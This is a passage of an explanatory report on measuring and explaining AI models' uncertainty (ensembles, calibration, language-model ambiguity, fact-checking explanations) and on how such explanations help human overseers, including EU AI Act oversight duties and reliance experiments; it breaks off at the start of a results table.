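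Evidence from ordinary photographs is mixed. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested uncertainty methods on increasingly corrupted pictures. On ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes, accuracy fell below 25% at the strongest corruption, but the scores from nearly all methods still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as on clean pictures. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the scores got worse as accuracy fell. The best detector of corrupted ImageNet pictures had been trained on corruptions of the same strength, and it lost its advantage when the corruption was one level stronger.

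### Can a model separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Even if the total uncertainty is right, the model may split it wrongly into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that the two estimates affect each other and that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Of the methods tested, ensembles separated the two best.

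Mucsányi and colleagues then tested the entropy identity on twelve methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, so pictures that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated this at 0.45 at most. The correlation was only 0.15 when they took the epistemic estimate from a method built to detect unfamiliar pictures and the aleatoric estimate from an ordinary network's entropy.

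In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) reply that correlated estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do not prove that a method has failed to separate the two. If noisy cases are also the ones the model knows least about, accurate estimates will be correlated. They therefore test a method by changing one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed. They vary the amount of training data to change epistemic uncertainty, and shuffle some of the labels to change aleatoric uncertainty. Each estimate should change with the errors caused by its own kind of uncertainty and not with those caused by the other.

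An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed half of this test. Its epistemic estimate correlated at 0.97 with errors due to too little data and at only 0.015 with errors due to shuffled labels. But its aleatoric estimate also had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with errors due to too little data. In the smaller experiments, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed.

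The results were much worse for an ensemble that started from pretrained weights, a common way to build a classifier. On CIFAR-10, its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with errors due to shuffled labels, compared with 0.312 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of the disagreement. De Jong and colleagues add that their test uses averages over a dataset, so a good result does not guarantee that the split is right for a single case.

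Results from medical imaging give some support for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 combinations of methods for outlining lung nodules, throat tumours and parts of the eye. In theory, the epistemic estimate should be better at detecting altered or unfamiliar images, and the aleatoric estimate should be better at predicting where human annotators disagree. This was true for most of the combinations, and ensembles did especially well. Without an ensemble, though, detection of unfamiliar images still depended partly on the method used to model aleatoric uncertainty.

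A small ensemble also limits how much of the total uncertainty can be epistemic. Suppose four of five members are certain of the first label and the fifth predicts (0.9, 0.1). The average is (0.98, 0.02), with a total entropy of 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033, or 34%, is epistemic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with two labels, this is the largest epistemic share five members can produce for this total. With 20 members, the share could reach 66%. An overseer who reads that a fairly confident prediction has mostly aleatoric uncertainty may therefore be seeing an effect of the ensemble's size.

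Larger networks tend to be more confident, so this limit affects them more. In the experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, but adding members to the ensemble raised it.

**Members that agree on a hedged prediction.** *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a more basic problem. In medical terms, its main example is a drug that works for either 90% or 10% of patients at clinic B, with both rates equally likely. All the available data come from clinic A, where half the patients respond in either case, so the data don't show which rate is true at clinic B. The possible predictions for a patient at clinic B are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the same as for the contradicting pair in the earlier example, so the epistemic part should be 0.368 nats.

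But the best single forecast is (0.5, 0.5), and well-trained networks all learn it. The ensemble then looks like the undecided pair, and the entropy identity classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight networks, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. No amount of data from clinic A would reduce that value, but the outcome of one patient at clinic B would reduce it to 0.146 on average.

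Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and it is usually measured by mutual information. Young concludes that the definition and the measure are inconsistent. A defender could answer that "more data" means any data, including data from clinic B. Young replies that the definition would then depend on which data someone can collect, and that in practice many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data.

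An ensemble's members can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the training data. For linear models with more weights than training examples, Young shows that doubling the standard deviation of the random starting weights quadruples the ensemble's variance on the same data. Real ensembles fall between these two extremes, so the proofs show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

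*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of each label instead of the entropy. This gives the contradicting pair an aleatoric part of 0.09 and an epistemic part of 0.16. But changing the formula cannot restore disagreement that training has removed. If every member predicts (0.5, 0.5), the epistemic part is zero under this formula too.

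Defenders of mutual information also point to its practical record. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites its success in active learning and in detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs, while accepting that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an explanation for this record. In their experiments, mutual information was often a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data, but a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. The second quantity is what matters when choosing which example to label, but an overseer who wants to know whether a doubt could ever be resolved needs the first.

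### What calibration repairs

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so predictions made with a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Developers commonly correct an overconfident model with temperature scaling. They divide all the logits by a constant, which they choose using data held back from training. For example, logits of 2.2 and 0 give a probability of 0.9. If such predictions are right only 75% of the time, dividing the logits by 2 gives 1.1 and 0, which lowers the probability to 0.75.

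Temperature scaling makes confidence estimates more accurate on average, but it does little to show which predictions are wrong. With two labels, it doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, so a confident error remains among the most confident predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues found that a temperature-scaled network was much better calibrated on ImageNet than an ordinary one, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

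Good overall calibration can hide a group of cases where the model does badly. Suppose a model makes a prediction for each of 1,000 patients with 90% confidence. It is right about 855 of the 900 familiar patients and 45 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. The model is perfectly calibrated overall because 90% of its predictions are correct, but it is wrong about more than half of the unfamiliar patients.

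Calibration cannot correct a wrong split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty either. In Young's example, the forecast of (0.5, 0.5) is perfectly calibrated across the possible versions of clinic B, since half the patients respond on average. An ensemble that gives this forecast would pass the calibration test even if its epistemic estimate were almost zero.

### What to check before explaining

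Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether to trust it, so developers have to compare it with real outcomes. They should do this and correct the calibration before producing any explanations, because the correction changes the quantity to be explained. For example, lowering a probability from 0.9 to 0.75 raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.562 nats, so an attribution made before the correction would divide the wrong total.

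Developers should check calibration separately for each important group of cases, and measure how well the uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones. On the retinal scans, egRUE did this best of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, with an AUROC of 0.786. The correct prediction still had the higher uncertainty in about a fifth of pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction.

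The test for unfamiliar inputs should use cases that the overseer is likely to meet, such as a rare disease or a new scanner. It should also include familiar diseases scanned on the new scanner, to show whether the score responds to the disease or the scanner. If developers plan to name the kind of uncertainty in the explanation, they can repeat the experiments by de Jong and colleagues on their own model, and add members to the ensemble to see whether the split between the kinds of uncertainty changes.

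None of these checks can reveal a confident error in an individual case. To estimate how common such errors are, someone has to verify a random sample of confident predictions by other means, such as a second test. Even if all 100 predictions in a sample are right, the true error rate among confident predictions could still be as high as about 3%.

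## How can a language model's uncertainty be explained in words?

The attribution methods described so far score each feature, and a language model's features are usually the words of the request. Word scores explain little when the request is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) uses the example "When did the series The Office end?" The British series ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013, so a model may give either year. A heatmap might highlight "Office", but the person who asked would not know that two series share the name.

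A model may be uncertain because it never learned a fact, such as when the American series ended. In that case, no word in the question is responsible for its doubt. When a model compares sources, its uncertainty often comes from a relation between two passages. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a claim and evidence that both contain the name "Rodney". Scoring each occurrence of the name separately does not show that the model matched them.

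### What carries over from gradients and variance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and outputs a probability distribution for each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that anyone explaining the model's uncertainty has to choose what to explain (a single token, the whole answer or its correctness) and what to use as features (tokens, sentences or documents). The uncertainty of a single token can be misleading. If a model is equally likely to start its answer with "Paris" or with "It's Paris", the first token has an entropy of 0.693 nats, even though the answer is Paris either way.

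In principle, gradients can still show which tokens affect a model's uncertainty. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score each token's influence on the next prediction, and one of its scores measures influence on uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens from the text, two of the scores, including that one, beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 forward and backward passes for each output token, which is too much computation for a model with a trillion parameters. Many models are also available only through a service that returns text, so outsiders cannot compute their gradients.

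Ensembles are harder to apply to large language models, because training several just to compare their answers costs too much. With a single model, the entropy identity classes uncertainty as aleatoric even when it comes from a fact the model doesn't know. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that telling missing facts apart from ambiguous requests matters in practice, because an agent should search or consult an expert when it lacks a fact but ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous.

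### Ambiguous question or missing knowledge?

A method published in 2023 gets around this by varying the question instead of the model. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question and answers each one. The entropy identity applies with clarifications in place of ensemble members, but the mutual information now measures the question's ambiguity.

Suppose the model answers 2013 whenever the question specifies the American series and 2003 whenever it specifies the British one. If both clarifications are equally likely, the total entropy is 0.693 nats. It falls to zero after clarification, so all of it is due to ambiguity. Now suppose the model hasn't learned either date and picks each year half the time, whichever series the question specifies. The total is still 0.693 nats, but clarification does not reduce it, so none of it is due to ambiguity.

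The second result is wrong because the question is as ambiguous as before. Nahum and colleagues call this epistemic leakage, since the model's ignorance has distorted the estimate of ambiguity. The opposite error occurs when two rewordings with the same meaning happen to get different answers. To avoid these errors, they measure ambiguity without using the answers. A model lists clarifications of the question and groups those that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is the ambiguity score.

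The tests covered questions about facts, questions about images and requests for database queries. The new method averaged an AUROC of 63.3, compared with 60.9 for the best method that uses answers, and generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. Asking the model whether the question was ambiguous averaged 58.2. None of these methods detects ambiguity well, since even the new one gives an ambiguous question a higher score than an unambiguous one in fewer than two pairs out of three.

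Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, try to find which phrase needs clarifying. In their example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. If all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is yes only for a customer at a financial institution, the probability of yes is 0.25 and the entropy is 0.562 nats. Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.216 nats on average, and clarifying the other then removes the remaining 0.347. Each phrase's Shapley value is the average of these two reductions, 0.281 nats.

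Shapley values work well here because they need only the model's answers, and a question has few ambiguous phrases. But the method generates clarifications for each phrase independently, so it would include combinations such as a robber at a riverbank, even though Lee and colleagues note that learning the man is a robber practically rules out the river. The method also relies on the model's answers, so the model's ignorance can distort the results in the way Nahum and colleagues describe.

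A more direct approach is to have a second model read the answers and identify the cause of the uncertainty. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions where the answers disagreed most. The second model labelled the cause as ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. To check the labels, they clarified each question and sampled again. For Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous factual questions, uncertainty fell by 37.1% where the label was ambiguity, 28.1% where it was both and 24.3% where it was a knowledge gap.

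The order is right, but the differences are modest. With GPT-3.5 on school science questions, entropy fell by 27.7%, 23.8% and 23.7%. Part of each fall would probably have happened without clarification, because questions chosen for unusually high entropy in one sample of ten will tend to have lower entropy in the next.

For knowledge gaps, the second model also names the missing fact. The researchers searched the web for it and added a short passage to the question. On the physics questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, while Llama 3 8B improved only from 28.3% to 34.8%. Searching for the question itself might have helped GPT-4o as much, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the diagnosis was correct. Of the 40 physics and chemistry questions the researchers inspected, the model still got 23 wrong with the extra passage, usually because of faulty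 logic or calculation, so missing knowledge was at best part of the cause of those errors.

All these methods need several calls to a model. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) instead identifies the kind of doubt from the model's internal state during a single answer. It starts with lists of words that express ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence or general uncertainty, and matching lists that express certainty. It then uses derivatives averaged over many texts to find the direction in the model's internal state that makes each word more likely. Subtracting the certainty direction from the uncertainty direction gives one axis for each kind of doubt, and every token in the model's reasoning gets a position on all four axes.

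A score that combines these positions with the average token entropy predicted wrong answers better than established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. Pushing the models' internal states along the axes also made them hesitate on simple questions, so the axes affect behaviour. These results support the overall score more than the four labels, because a model could be uncertain when it should be and still be labelled "ambiguous" when it lacks a fact.

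### Explaining conflicts between sources

Fact-checkers often have to weigh conflicting evidence. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces fact-checking CLUE (Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations) for this task. The model receives a claim and two passages of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral.

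The method first computes the entropy of the verdict from the logits of the three labels. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.898 nats, out of a maximum of 1.099.

Fact-checking CLUE then looks for pairs of text spans that the model connects. A language model contains many attention heads, components that control how much each token draws on the others. CLUE takes the last-layer head that matters most to the verdict, and measures the attention between the claim and each passage and between the two passages. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked tokens, and each group yields a pair of short spans from different texts. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

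Finally, the researchers put the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt and ask the model for its verdict and an explanation of how these pairs affect its confidence. A second version also steers the model's attention toward the pairs while it writes. The researchers find the 100 attention heads that change the entropy most when switched off. In those heads, they multiply the attention on every token outside the pairs by 0.01 and rescale the total to 1. A head that gave the pairs 20% of its attention would then give them 96%.

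A weakness of this design is that it takes the pairs from the head that matters most to the verdict, and the text that most affects the verdict may not be what makes the model uncertain. Some spans are also incomplete or unclear, such as "D" for "vitamin D". A manual check of 150 pairs found such spans in 35 of them, and found that GPT-4o had labelled 129 pairs correctly.

Sun and colleagues ran the method on Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B. They used 600 cases each from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, and DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking. The plain prompt they compared it with also asked the model to find the most influential pairs and explain their effect, but did not supply any pairs.

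To measure faithfulness, they made 12 copies of each input and inserted a random adjective or adverb into each copy. They recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. The score is the correlation between these two measurements, because a faithful explanation should tend to mention the words that change the entropy most.

| | Plain prompt | Fact-checking CLUE | With steering |
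|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, average of three models and two datasets | −0.094 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Faithfulness, reasoning model on HealthVer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Average rank for helpfulness (1 is best) | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Average rank for overall quality (1 is best) | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

With the plain prompt, the explanations were slightly less likely to mention a word that changed the entropy than one that did not. Fact-checking CLUE reversed this, but the correlation was only 0.062, so changes in entropy account for less than half a percent of the variation in which words the explanations mention. The choice of model made more difference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, scored 0.12 with the plain prompt, higher than any of the other three models did with steering.

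The human ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. Twelve people each ranked three explanations for each of ten claims, and two of the three explanations came from fact-checking CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, but random ranking would have given 67%. The average ranks, which avoid this problem, differ by at most 0.16. Agreement between the raters was also low, below 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 for 18 of the 20 combinations of criterion and claim set. The ratings don't measure whether such explanations improve decisions, which a later experiment with 208 people tested.

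### Concepts in place of words

Some causes of uncertainty are spread over many words and many cases. To find them, Roberts and colleagues sort inputs into two groups, those a classifier is certain about and those it is uncertain about. They also break the classifier's internal activations into a few dozen recurring patterns, called concepts. They then vary the strength of each concept and compute its total Sobol index for the probability that an input belongs to the uncertain group. Sobol indices are practical because there are only dozens of concepts to vary.

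They applied this to BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they had trained to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Among the uncertain predictions of "physician", the most important concept responded to female pronouns and correlated at 0.3 with the person's recorded gender. Removing this concept changed the model's prediction for many professors and chiropractors it had wrongly classed as physicians. An overseer looking at a single biography would probably not notice this pattern.

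A person still has to name the concept by reading the highlighted excerpts and deciding what they have in common. In this case, the excerpts also included "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist". The correlation is only 0.3, so "gender" describes the concept only partially. Roberts and colleagues also suspect that the Sobol indices work poorly on very uncertain inputs, where changing one concept may barely affect the uncertainty.

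### Do the words match the measured uncertainty?

The simplest way to explain uncertainty in words is a hedge such as "possibly". To test hedges, researchers compare how decisive each statement sounds with how confident the model is. They measure confidence by whether the model's other sampled answers agree with the statement. If a model states an answer as certain (a decisiveness of 1) but its confidence is 0.4, the gap is 0.6. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a score of 0.5 means decisiveness and confidence are unrelated, and that a model that always sounds certain also scores 0.5. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that every model it tested scored close to 0.5 or lower without special instructions. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the score by up to 0.2, but they still often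 failed to hedge when their confidence was low.

A longer statement could describe all the answers the model might give. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger et al., 2025) tests whether such a summary matches the model's actual answers. A second model guesses a hidden word in a new answer from the first model, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of guesses should match. The score measures how much they differ, so a lower score is better.

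Llama 3.3 70B scored 94 (lower is better) when it gave an ordinary answer with no mention of uncertainty. It did worse when asked to summarise its possible answers (98), and worse still when it reasoned about them first (104). Models trained for reasoning did no better. With Qwen2.5 72B, the summary written after reasoning offered several answers on 36% of questions even though the model's sampled answers all agreed.

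Sampling 20 answers and having the model summarise them did work, lowering Llama's score to 88. Across the models tested, this took 4.5 seconds per question on average, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary answer. The summary can show an overseer that the model's answers are split between 2003 and 2013, but it may not mention that there are two series.

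## When would knowing the source change an overseer's decision?

An explanation of a model's uncertainty is worth having if it sometimes leads the overseer to a better decision. To find out when it does, one can list the overseer's options, calculate the expected loss of each, and check whether the best option changes once the overseer knows the source. The value of the explanation is the average reduction in expected loss. Straub and colleagues recommend using the same kind of information value to decide what to measure.

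### When the score is enough

Suppose the model's confidence is calibrated, a wrong answer costs $100, and referring the case to a specialist, who is always right, costs $20. At 70% confidence, accepting the model's answer costs $30 on average, so the overseer should refer the case. At 90%, accepting costs $10 on average, so the overseer should accept the answer. The two options cost the same at 80%.

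Now suppose an attribution shows that the model is only 70% sure because of a blurred edge in the scan. The overseer can't retake the scan and knows nothing about the patient that the model lacks. If predictions with this score are right 70% of the time whatever the attribution highlights, the expected loss is still 30 for accepting and 20 for referring. The overseer would therefore refer the case with or without the attribution, even if it is faithful.

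Knowing the source can change the decision if the overseer can fix the source, has information about it that the model lacks, or learns from it that the score is unreliable.

### Sources that the overseer can repair

Suppose the overseer has a third option, a recheck such as taking a new photograph, which costs 8. In half of the cases where the model is 70% sure, the source of uncertainty can be fixed, and a recheck makes the model 95% sure. In the other half, a recheck changes nothing.

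Here "95% sure" refers to whichever answer the model gives after the recheck. The recheck must sometimes reverse the original answer, because otherwise the model should have been 95% sure from the start. With these numbers, it confirms that answer about 72% of the time and reverses it about 28%.

| Option | Cost if the source is repairable | Cost if it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 30 | 30 | 30 |
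| Refer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recheck, then accept or refer | 8 + 5 = 13 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 20.5 |

An overseer who doesn't know the source should refer every case, at a cost of 20 each. An overseer who knows the source can recheck the repairable cases and refer the rest, at an average cost of (13 + 20)/2 = 16.5 per case. The explanation therefore saves an average of 3.5 per case.

Explanations are sometimes wrong, though. Referring a case that a recheck would have resolved costs 7, and rechecking a case that a recheck can't help costs 8. If the explanation identifies the wrong source with probability e, the average cost is 16.5 + 7.5e. The explanation stops being worth anything when this reaches 20, at an e of about 0.47. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so an explanation only slightly more accurate than that still has some value here, but not much. At an error rate of 20%, the saving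 falls to 2.

This tolerance for errors depends on the even split between repairable and other sources. If 90% of the sources were repairable, the overseer would recheck everything, at an average cost of 14.5. A perfect explanation would save only 0.8, and following one that was wrong more than 11% of the time would be worse than having none. If only 10% were repairable, the overseer would refer everything, a perfect explanation would save 0.7, and the error limit would be about 9%. Explanations help most when the split is close to even, because a standing rule does almost as well when nearly all the doubtful cases have the same kind of source.

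The value of an explanation also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a recheck of a repairable case always raises that confidence to 95%. The explanation is then worth 3.5 whenever the model is less than 80% sure, because the overseer would otherwise refer the case. At 85%, accepting costs 15 and rechecking a repairable case costs 13, so the explanation is worth only 1. Above 87%, accepting costs less than any recheck and the explanation is worth nothing, so a hospital with these costs could omit it.

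An explanation can inform an overseer's decision only if it separates sources of uncertainty by what the overseer can do about them. The label "epistemic" is too broad for this, since it can cover both a blurred photograph and an unfamiliar disease.

An explanation can also show what would change a model's confidence without showing the overseer anything to fix. Le (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, made an early case for explaining why a model is or isn't confident. In one of Le's examples, a model is 70% confident that an employee will leave, and the explanation is that its confidence would have been 40% if the employee's daily rate had been 400 instead of 300. A manager who trusts the payroll record has nothing to recheck, but the explanation would matter if the 300 might be a typing error.

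### What the overseer knows and the model does not

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang and colleagues give the example of a 71-year-old man who drinks and smokes but has a good diet. A screening model wrongly predicts that he has lung cancer, with an uncertainty score of 0.916. Their method attributes 0.48 of this to the field "Smoker: yes", 0.24 to his sex, 0.11 to alcohol and 0.07 to his age. An oncologist who saw the case said a yes/no field was insufficient: "We must know how much he smokes."

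With this method, a high attribution score means only that the model reconstructed the value badly and that the value mattered to the prediction. The oncologist could tell that the field was too coarse from knowing that the risk of lung cancer depends on how much a person smokes. Someone without that knowledge might have checked that the man smokes, found that the record was correct and missed the problem.

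This example uses invented numbers to calculate the value of the oncologist's question. Suppose the model is 70% sure that a smoker has the disease. Among patients like him, three quarters of those with the disease smoke heavily, compared with one quarter of those without it. If he smokes heavily, the odds rise from 7:3 to 21:3, or 87.5%. Accepting the model's answer then has an expected loss of 12.5, compared with 20 for a referral. If he smokes lightly, the odds fall to 7:9, or about 44%, and the overseer should still refer him. About 60% of such patients smoke heavily, so asking reduces the average loss from 20 to 15.5. The question takes a few seconds, and it is worth asking if the loss from asking is less than 4.5.

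The oncologist could have asked the question without seeing any explanation. But each record in this dataset has 20 features, and nobody has time to follow up on all of them for every patient, so the attribution helps by suggesting where to start.

It can also steer the overseer away from something important. The man's body mass index was 17.7, and its attribution was 0.00, which means only that the value added nothing to the model's uncertainty score. Wang and colleagues describe this value as good, but it is below 18.5, the usual threshold for being underweight. Unexplained weight loss can be a sign of lung cancer, so a doctor might well want to ask whether he has lost weight.

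The model also has no column for the amount smoked, so the overseer can't enter the answer to the oncologist's question. The overseer has to combine the answer with the model's score, as in the calculation above, or the developers have to add the column and retrain the model. The example is one comment on one record, so it doesn't show whether the extra detail would have corrected the prediction.

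### Sources that discredit the score

An explanation can also show that a score doesn't apply to a particular case. In the earlier example, the model is 90% confident about every patient, but it is right about 95% of the 900 familiar ones and only 45% of the 100 unfamiliar ones. An overseer who sees only the score will accept every prediction, at an average cost of 10. If the explanations show which patients are unfamiliar, the overseer can refer those and accept the rest, which lowers the average cost to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5.

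This only works if the overseer knows that the model does badly on unfamiliar patients, which someone has to find out by comparing past predictions with outcomes. A developer who has made that comparison can also correct the score, so that it shows 45% for the unfamiliar patients and 95% for the others. The overseer would then make the same decisions from the score alone. The benefit lasts only until the developer corrects the score, which may take a long time if unfamiliar cases are rare and outcomes are slow to arrive.

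### Being able to act on the explanation

All of these savings assume an overseer who is free to choose the cheapest option and able to recognise it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers are effective at reducing risk only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
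- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk

Causal power matters most directly to the worked case, because an overseer who can't order a recheck refers every case and incurs a loss of 20, with or without the explanation. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A recheck would also be a pseudo-option if its waiting list were longer than the decision deadline.

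Epistemic access is the condition that explanations are supposed to improve, but the oncologist's reply shows how much it also depends on expertise. It takes time as well. If each unit of cost in the worked case is €10, a perfect explanation is worth €35, or about 17 minutes of a doctor's time at €120 an hour. If the explanation is wrong a fifth of the time, that falls to 10 minutes. An overseer with a few seconds per case won't benefit at all. Sterz and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which outputs a person should review. That would leave more time for each one.

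They also discuss letting overseers form their own view before seeing the model's output, because people who see it first tend to notice the facts that agree with it. In the smoker example, the explanation is valuable because of the overseer's independent knowledge, which is a good reason to protect that knowledge from the model's influence.

Overseers can lose self-control through exhaustion or boredom, and badly designed incentives can give them the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseers who have to file a report whenever they override the system, and so may leave outputs alone if they can't easily justify a change. The overseer's interests then differ from the patient's. An explanation might help by giving the overseer a reason to put in the report.

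### The legal duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

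Article 14 doesn't mention uncertainty or its sources. It refers to "interpretation tools", which could include an uncertainty attribution, but providers don't have to supply one. Sterz and colleagues point out that the article's list of what overseers must be able to do covers the system's output but never mentions its input. In the smoker example, the useful insight was about the input.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has duties that partly fill this gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must choose overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. Where deployers control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This data duty probably wouldn't have helped with the smoker, because a hospital can make sure that the yes/no field is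 accurate but can't add a column to somebody else's model. Neither article mentions time, although "support" might cover it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the wording of either article. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to a lung cancer screening model.

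Even then, Article 14 may not apply to some systems. The new regulation lets the European Commission limit how the article applies to AI in regulated products where the rules for those products protect people at least as well. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers new units of the same model, so a hospital could buy a screening system in 2029 that Article 14 doesn't cover.

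The meaning of effective oversight also remains vague. Harmonised standards are meant to make the Act's requirements concrete, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the first of these standards for high-risk AI, which covers the provider's quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

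## Do people decide better when told why a model is unsure?

In the worked cases above, the explanation saved money because the overseer always chose the cheapest option. Real people may misread an explanation, ignore it, or find it persuasive when the model is wrong. Only a few experiments have tested explanations of a model's uncertainty on people, and just one measured whether participants accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones.

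### What to measure

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Measuring it requires both the share of correct outputs that people accept and the share of incorrect outputs that they accept. The gap between these shares shows how well people distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Overall accuracy can rise even when overseers get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. An overseer who accepts 70% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones decides correctly in 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 62.5% of cases. If an explanation makes the model more persuasive and raises both acceptance rates by 10 points, the overseer decides correctly in 67.5% of cases but is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On harder questions,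 where explanations of uncertainty matter most, the model might be right only half the time, and the same change would leave the overseer's accuracy at 55%.

Many studies instead ask people how much they liked an explanation, trusted the system or felt confident. These ratings can go up while decisions stay the same. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students solve visual puzzles in three steps. The students got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI model's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation of that answer. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after they saw the answer, then rose to 3.81 after they saw the explanation.

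### Fact-checking with and without an explanation

The experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. In it, 208 people each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model had predicted "true" or "false" from two evidence documents. Participants saw the prediction and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could click to open the documents.

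About a third of the participants also saw an explanation of the uncertainty made with fact-checking CLUE. These explanations describe where the evidence conflicts and agrees. Another third saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict. The rest saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty score.

In early pilot sessions, people read the evidence, judged the claim themselves and paid little attention to the model. The researchers therefore asked people to choose between using the model's prediction and doing more research, instead of between "true" and "false", and gave them five minutes per claim. The model was right about half of the claims.

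| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
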